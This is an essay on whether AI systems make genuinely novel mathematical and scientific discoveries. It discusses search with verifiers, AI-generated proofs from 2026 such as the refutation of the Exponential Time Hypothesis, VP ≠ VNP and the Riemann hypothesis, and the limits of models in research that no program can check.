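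Blind repetition also has limits. Suppose a proof has ten steps and the model gets each one right once in 100 attempts. It would get all ten right once in 10²⁰ attempts, too rarely to be practical. But if the verifier can check each step separately, the model needs about 100 attempts per step, or 1,000 in all. Most practical systems therefore look for partial progress and build on it.

In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), language models propose changes to a computer program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the system keeps good versions as starting points for further changes. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, while the schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method for 2 × 2 tables that takes 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice gives 7 × 7 =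 49 for the larger tables. Until AlphaEvolve, nobody had improved on 49 for complex numbers with a method of this type. On a collection of more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75 percent of cases and beat it in about 20 percent.

Laboratory experiments can also serve as the verifier. Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, used a model trained on natural proteins to design new versions of green fluorescent protein, which makes some jellyfish glow. They gave the model a few features that the protein needs to glow, and it filled in the rest. One of the first designs they tested glowed faintly. They had the model generate more designs from that one and found a much brighter protein, which they named esmGFP.

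The closest known fluorescent protein differs from esmGFP at 96 of 229 positions, so the two are 58 percent identical. By the researchers' estimate, natural fluorescent proteins this far apart are separated by more than 500 million years of evolution. A random string of amino acids would be even further from any known protein, but it would almost certainly not glow. The distance is interesting because a laboratory test showed that esmGFP does. In the terms used earlier for salads, esmGFP is still a new member of a known category, because the researchers asked for a green fluorescent protein.

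Recent AI-assisted searches in number theory found new results with an old method. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank is the number of independent solutions in fractions from which one can build infinitely many others. According to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026), the searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November 2026, using a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. The curves are new, and anyone can check the solutions. A record like this can be strong evidence that an output is new while providing almost no evidence that the idea behind it is new.

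### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis contradicted what most of the relevant literature assumed. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with n variables that can each be true or false. The puzzle lists conditions, each involving three variables, and the task is to decide whether any assignment meets them all. Trying every assignment takes 2^n attempts. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs exponential time, meaning at least 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0.

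Researchers then used the hypothesis to show that many other problems are hard, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog about the field. OpenAI's algorithm solves 3-SAT in a time whose main factor is

2^(O(n × log log n / √(log n))).

The hypothesis fails because the number multiplying n shrinks toward zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed c. It shrinks extremely slowly. If we use logarithms to base 2 and ignore the constant hidden in the O, it is 1 for n = 2¹⁶, 0.75 for n = 2⁶⁴ and 0.5 for n = 2²⁵⁶. For scale, 2²⁵⁶ is not far short of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

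The algorithm is useless in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the faster of the algorithm's two versions simply tries every assignment unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far too many for any computer to store. Szeider also confirmed that the Lean version states the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound.

This means that nobody could have found the algorithm by running programs and keeping the fast ones, because it would have looked no better than exhaustive search on any puzzle that a computer could hold. A system like AlphaEvolve that timed its candidates would have discarded it. Only a proof could show its advantage, so the model had to produce an argument about inputs too large for any computer to hold.

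Anthropic independently refuted the hypothesis at about the same time. According to *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input, using 14 million output tokens, or roughly 10 million words. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

The novelty of the ideas is harder to judge. The paper cites 92 earlier works, including some on the complexity of satisfiability, some on tensors (tables of numbers with more than two dimensions) and several on octonions, an eight-dimensional number system with no obvious connection to logic puzzles. This suggests the model combined tools from distant fields, but a reference list doesn't show how much the proof depends on each source, and the researchers could have added some of the references later.

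Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted shorter proofs within days, and a month later *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler one. An elementary proof needs no advanced machinery, so people apparently already had the tools to find one, but most of them were not looking. The simpler proofs do not make the original idea less new, since many original ideas look easy once somebody has explained them.

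This case counts against the idea that models can only repeat the prevailing view in their data. Two companies' models disproved the hypothesis, even though a large literature took it as a starting point. A model that continued that literature in the most typical way would have produced another paper that assumed the hypothesis. However, Fortnow points out that the result gives nothing new for some other famous hard problems, such as finding the shortest tour through a list of cities.

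### VP and VNP

Experts have said more about the ideas in the proof that VP ≠ VNP, which concerns two formulas that look almost the same, the determinant and the permanent. For a 2 × 2 table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both are sums with one term for each way of choosing one entry from every row and column. A 20 × 20 table has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms. The determinant's minus signs allow a shortcut that computes it in a few thousand steps. Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s that the permanent has no comparable shortcut.

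On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that Valiant was right. Anthropic's shows that any method that uses only additions and multiplications needs at least about

2^((log n)^(4/3)) = n^((log n)^(1/3))

steps, leaving out a constant. With logarithms to base 2, this is n² for n = 2⁸, n⁴ for n = 2⁶⁴ and n¹⁰ for n = 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The power keeps growing, so no fixed power of n is enough. The best known method takes about 2^n steps, which leaves a very large gap.

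In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow describes how Anthropic's proof works. A variant of Strassen's asymptotic spectrum, a theory for comparing tensors, splits the problem into two cases. A rank argument handles one case and diagonalization handles the other. Diagonalization goes back to Georg Cantor in the nineteenth century. Given a list of sequences of 0s and 1s, it builds a new sequence that differs from the first sequence in the first digit, from the second in the second digit, and so on, so it cannot be on the list. Complexity theorists use the same trick to construct a problem that every algorithm on a list gets wrong.

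Fortnow surveyed the uses of diagonalization in 2000. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson calls the technique "the oldest trick in the book" in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). After a first look, he thought both companies' proofs used a highly nontrivial "compression" before the diagonalization. He also expects diagonalization to explain how the proofs avoid a known barrier, a theorem that rules out a broad class of more direct arguments.

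Every named ingredient is therefore old or a variant of something old. The combination is new and differs from what experts had been trying. Mathematicians had developed a research programme, geometric complexity theory, that used algebraic geometry to attack this question first, but Anthropic's proof uses essentially no algebraic geometry. If this is recombination, the parts are entire proof techniques, and people had failed for more than 40 years to choose parts that fit together. The compression step may also contain a new idea, but a first look is not enough to tell.

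Both companies' models had presumably learned from much the same mathematical literature, and they produced similar proofs. This resembles the result from Kadkhodaie and colleagues, who trained two image models on different faces and found that they produced nearly the same new pictures. But perhaps the problem has only one accessible solution, in which case human mathematicians would eventually have found it too. Mathematicians often make the same discovery independently, and people don't usually take this as a sign that they lack originality.

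### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous of the 2026 proofs says the least about whether its ideas are new, because nobody has published a readable account of them. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about the zeros of the zeta function, a formula closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Apart from some trivial ones, all the zeros lie in a vertical strip of width 1, and the hypothesis says that they are all exactly on its centre line. A zero could therefore be at most 1/2 from the line. An earlier AI proof had already reduced this to 3/8, as Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes. ("Stochastic parrots" is a dismissive name for language models from 2021, which Aaronson uses ironically.)

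On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had produced with Claude of a more general version. The proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean code, probably more than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The next day, the organizations behind Lean and its main library confirmed the proof using several independent checkers.

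Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge chose not to publish an explanation in ordinary language. Alpöge first said the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted he was joking and gave the real figure as about 60,000. He suspects most of the material is unnecessary.

The proof's length is poor evidence for or against its novelty. A very long proof might consist of routine calculations that no person would have the patience for, or it might contain a new method buried in unnecessary detail. Until somebody extracts the main argument, mathematicians can't tell whether the model combined known methods or invented one. It is also unclear how much of the direction came from Alpöge. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) devotes a section to this question.

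The proof does help answer a different objection, which is that a company that tries thousands of open problems and announces the ones it solves may just be finding those that happen to suit its models. On October 6, for example, OpenAI released 372 results at once. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who argues that the Riemann hypothesis removes this doubt because people had named it for decades as the test to watch. This is a good argument about how hard a problem AI can solve, but it has no bearing on whether the solution contains a new method.

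### A strange new code

The best evidence for a new method comes from OpenAI's October release, which included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a less famous problem. The conjecture says, roughly, that for many optimization problems, finding even a nearly optimal solution is hopelessly slow. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes text messages about the proof from Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson and has worked toward the conjecture for many years.

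Proofs in this area typically depend on a code, a way of writing information with enough redundancy that a quick test can detect errors. Specialists had used the "long code" and the "short code". According to Moshkovitz, the new proof uses neither of these but "a completely new bizarre code", built recursively. She also found the paper horribly written, with many references to earlier work but no explanation of why that work applied.

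This is a first impression from the evening of the release, and a recursive construction may turn out to be made of familiar pieces. Moshkovitz also suspects that a proof using a more natural, already known code may exist. But she knew the existing codes well, so her failure to recognize this one is stronger evidence of novelty than a non-specialist's would be.

David Harvey, a mathematician at UNSW Sydney, had a similar reaction to another result from the same release. In 2019, Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found a way to multiply two n-digit numbers in about n log n steps, and most experts thought no faster method was possible. OpenAI's model found one that takes about n(log n)^(1−ε) steps for some small positive ε. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, Harvey (2026) congratulates the model on "its brilliant ideas". He adds that, unlike this result,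 most of the other surprising results in the release had at least been expected to be true.

Public models have also contributed ideas. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song used GPT-6.2 Astra to find a faster method for the classic problem of connecting all the points of a network at the lowest total cost. For decades, researchers had wanted a method this fast that did not rely on random choices. The three say that the main ideas came entirely from the AI, with minimal intellectual input from them, and that they then checked and simplified the argument.

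### Whether imitation can discover

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in 2026 that learning by imitation cannot discover anything. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. An imitator is trained to match what somebody else did, so if it finds something better, the training formula treats the difference as an error. On this view, discovery requires trying something and finding out whether it worked, and imitation lacks the second step.

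One reply is that imitation gives reinforcement learning a much better place to start. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutton in 2025, argued this afterwards and described the two as complementary. The arithmetic of search supports him. Suppose that a short proof is 1,000 tokens long and that there are 100,000 possible tokens. A program choosing tokens at random would write this proof once in 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ attempts, which is too rare for even a perfect verifier to help. Imitation makes sensible mathematical steps common enough that a search has some chance of finding a proof.

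Another reply is that a success can count as a discovery even if the model learns nothing from it. A model that has only learned to imitate can generate a million candidates, and if a proof checker accepts one, people have a new theorem. Sutton could respond that the discovery required both the model and the checker. That seems right, but human scientists also depend on experiments to find out which of their ideas are correct.

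The 2026 proofs refute the claim that systems built on language models cannot make discoveries, but not Sutton's narrower claim about pure imitation, since the leading companies also train their models with rewards for correct answers. The proofs also don't show how much those rewards contributed. Measuring that would require giving a base model the same problems, the same verifier and as many tokens, and nobody appears to have done so with a problem of this difficulty.

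### Transformational creativity

*On the Creativity of AI Agents* makes a more limited claim than Sutton does. The claim is that agents, meaning systems in which a language model plans, uses tools and acts over many steps, cannot change the rules of a field, which Boden calls transformational creativity. One clear example of an agent doing this would refute the claim.

Whether any of the proofs does more than explore a space defined by existing rules depends on which rules count. The more reasonable choice is the rules that mathematicians follow in practice, meaning the methods they use and the statements they take for granted. Lean accepts only steps that follow from fixed axioms, so if the axioms are the rules, every proof it checks only explores the space they define. The same would be true of every proof by a human mathematician, including the ones that founded new branches of the subject.

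By this standard, the VP ≠ VNP result looks like a brilliant combination. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changed what a field could assume, although Kekulé's ring changed chemistry more deeply. The strongest candidate for a new method is the code in the Unique Games proof. If other researchers learn to use it on other problems, it will be hard to deny that a model founded a new method. For now, the claim looks doubtful, but the evidence isn't strong enough to refute it.

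These cases also hardly test the part of creativity that involves choosing a question nobody had thought to ask, or a definition that makes an old subject clearer. People posed the Riemann hypothesis, Valiant's conjecture and the Unique Games Conjecture, and the models answered them. Harvey says that AI now does mathematical research far better than any human, but limits this claim to the part that involves "solving hard problems". A proof checker can't reward choosing well, because a dull definition is as valid as a good one.

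P versus NP, which asks whether every puzzle whose solution is easy to check is also easy to solve, could provide a clearer test. Fortnow believes the answer is no but expects no proof in his lifetime, "by man or machine". In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he argues that a proof must rule out every possible fast algorithm and that mathematicians have no good approach to build on. He compares using language models on the problem with having cavemen cooperate to reach the moon. If mathematicians do lack a good approach, an AI proof would almost have to contain a new one.

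A reader of the blog replied that people might once have said the same about the densest way to stack spheres, which also requires ruling out infinitely many arrangements. Mathematicians eventually solved that problem with techniques that did not exist when Kepler posed it. Aaronson now expects a proof that P ≠ NP fairly soon. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) describes this change of mind, which followed an OpenAI model's proof about multiplying large n × n tables of numbers. Many experts were confident that the number of steps could be reduced to nearly n², but the model proved that the lowest possible power of n is 9/4. Aaronson had not expected any proof of a limit above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. Both are experts on the problem, and they disagree largely about whether models can supply an approach that nobody has yet.

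### Research without a proof checker

Models look much less inventive in research where no program can check the answer. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

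This evidence comes from one organization's tasks, and "reused existing ideas" would also describe much competent human research. The tasks also probably gave models far less opportunity to search than the 14 million tokens behind Anthropic's refutation. But the faults are the ones we would expect from the arithmetic of search. A model that relies on its first attempt samples only once, so it is likely to produce something typical. More attempts would help only if the model could identify the best one. A model that rates its own output above better work is a poor judge, and could discard a rare good idea even if it generated one in a million attempts.
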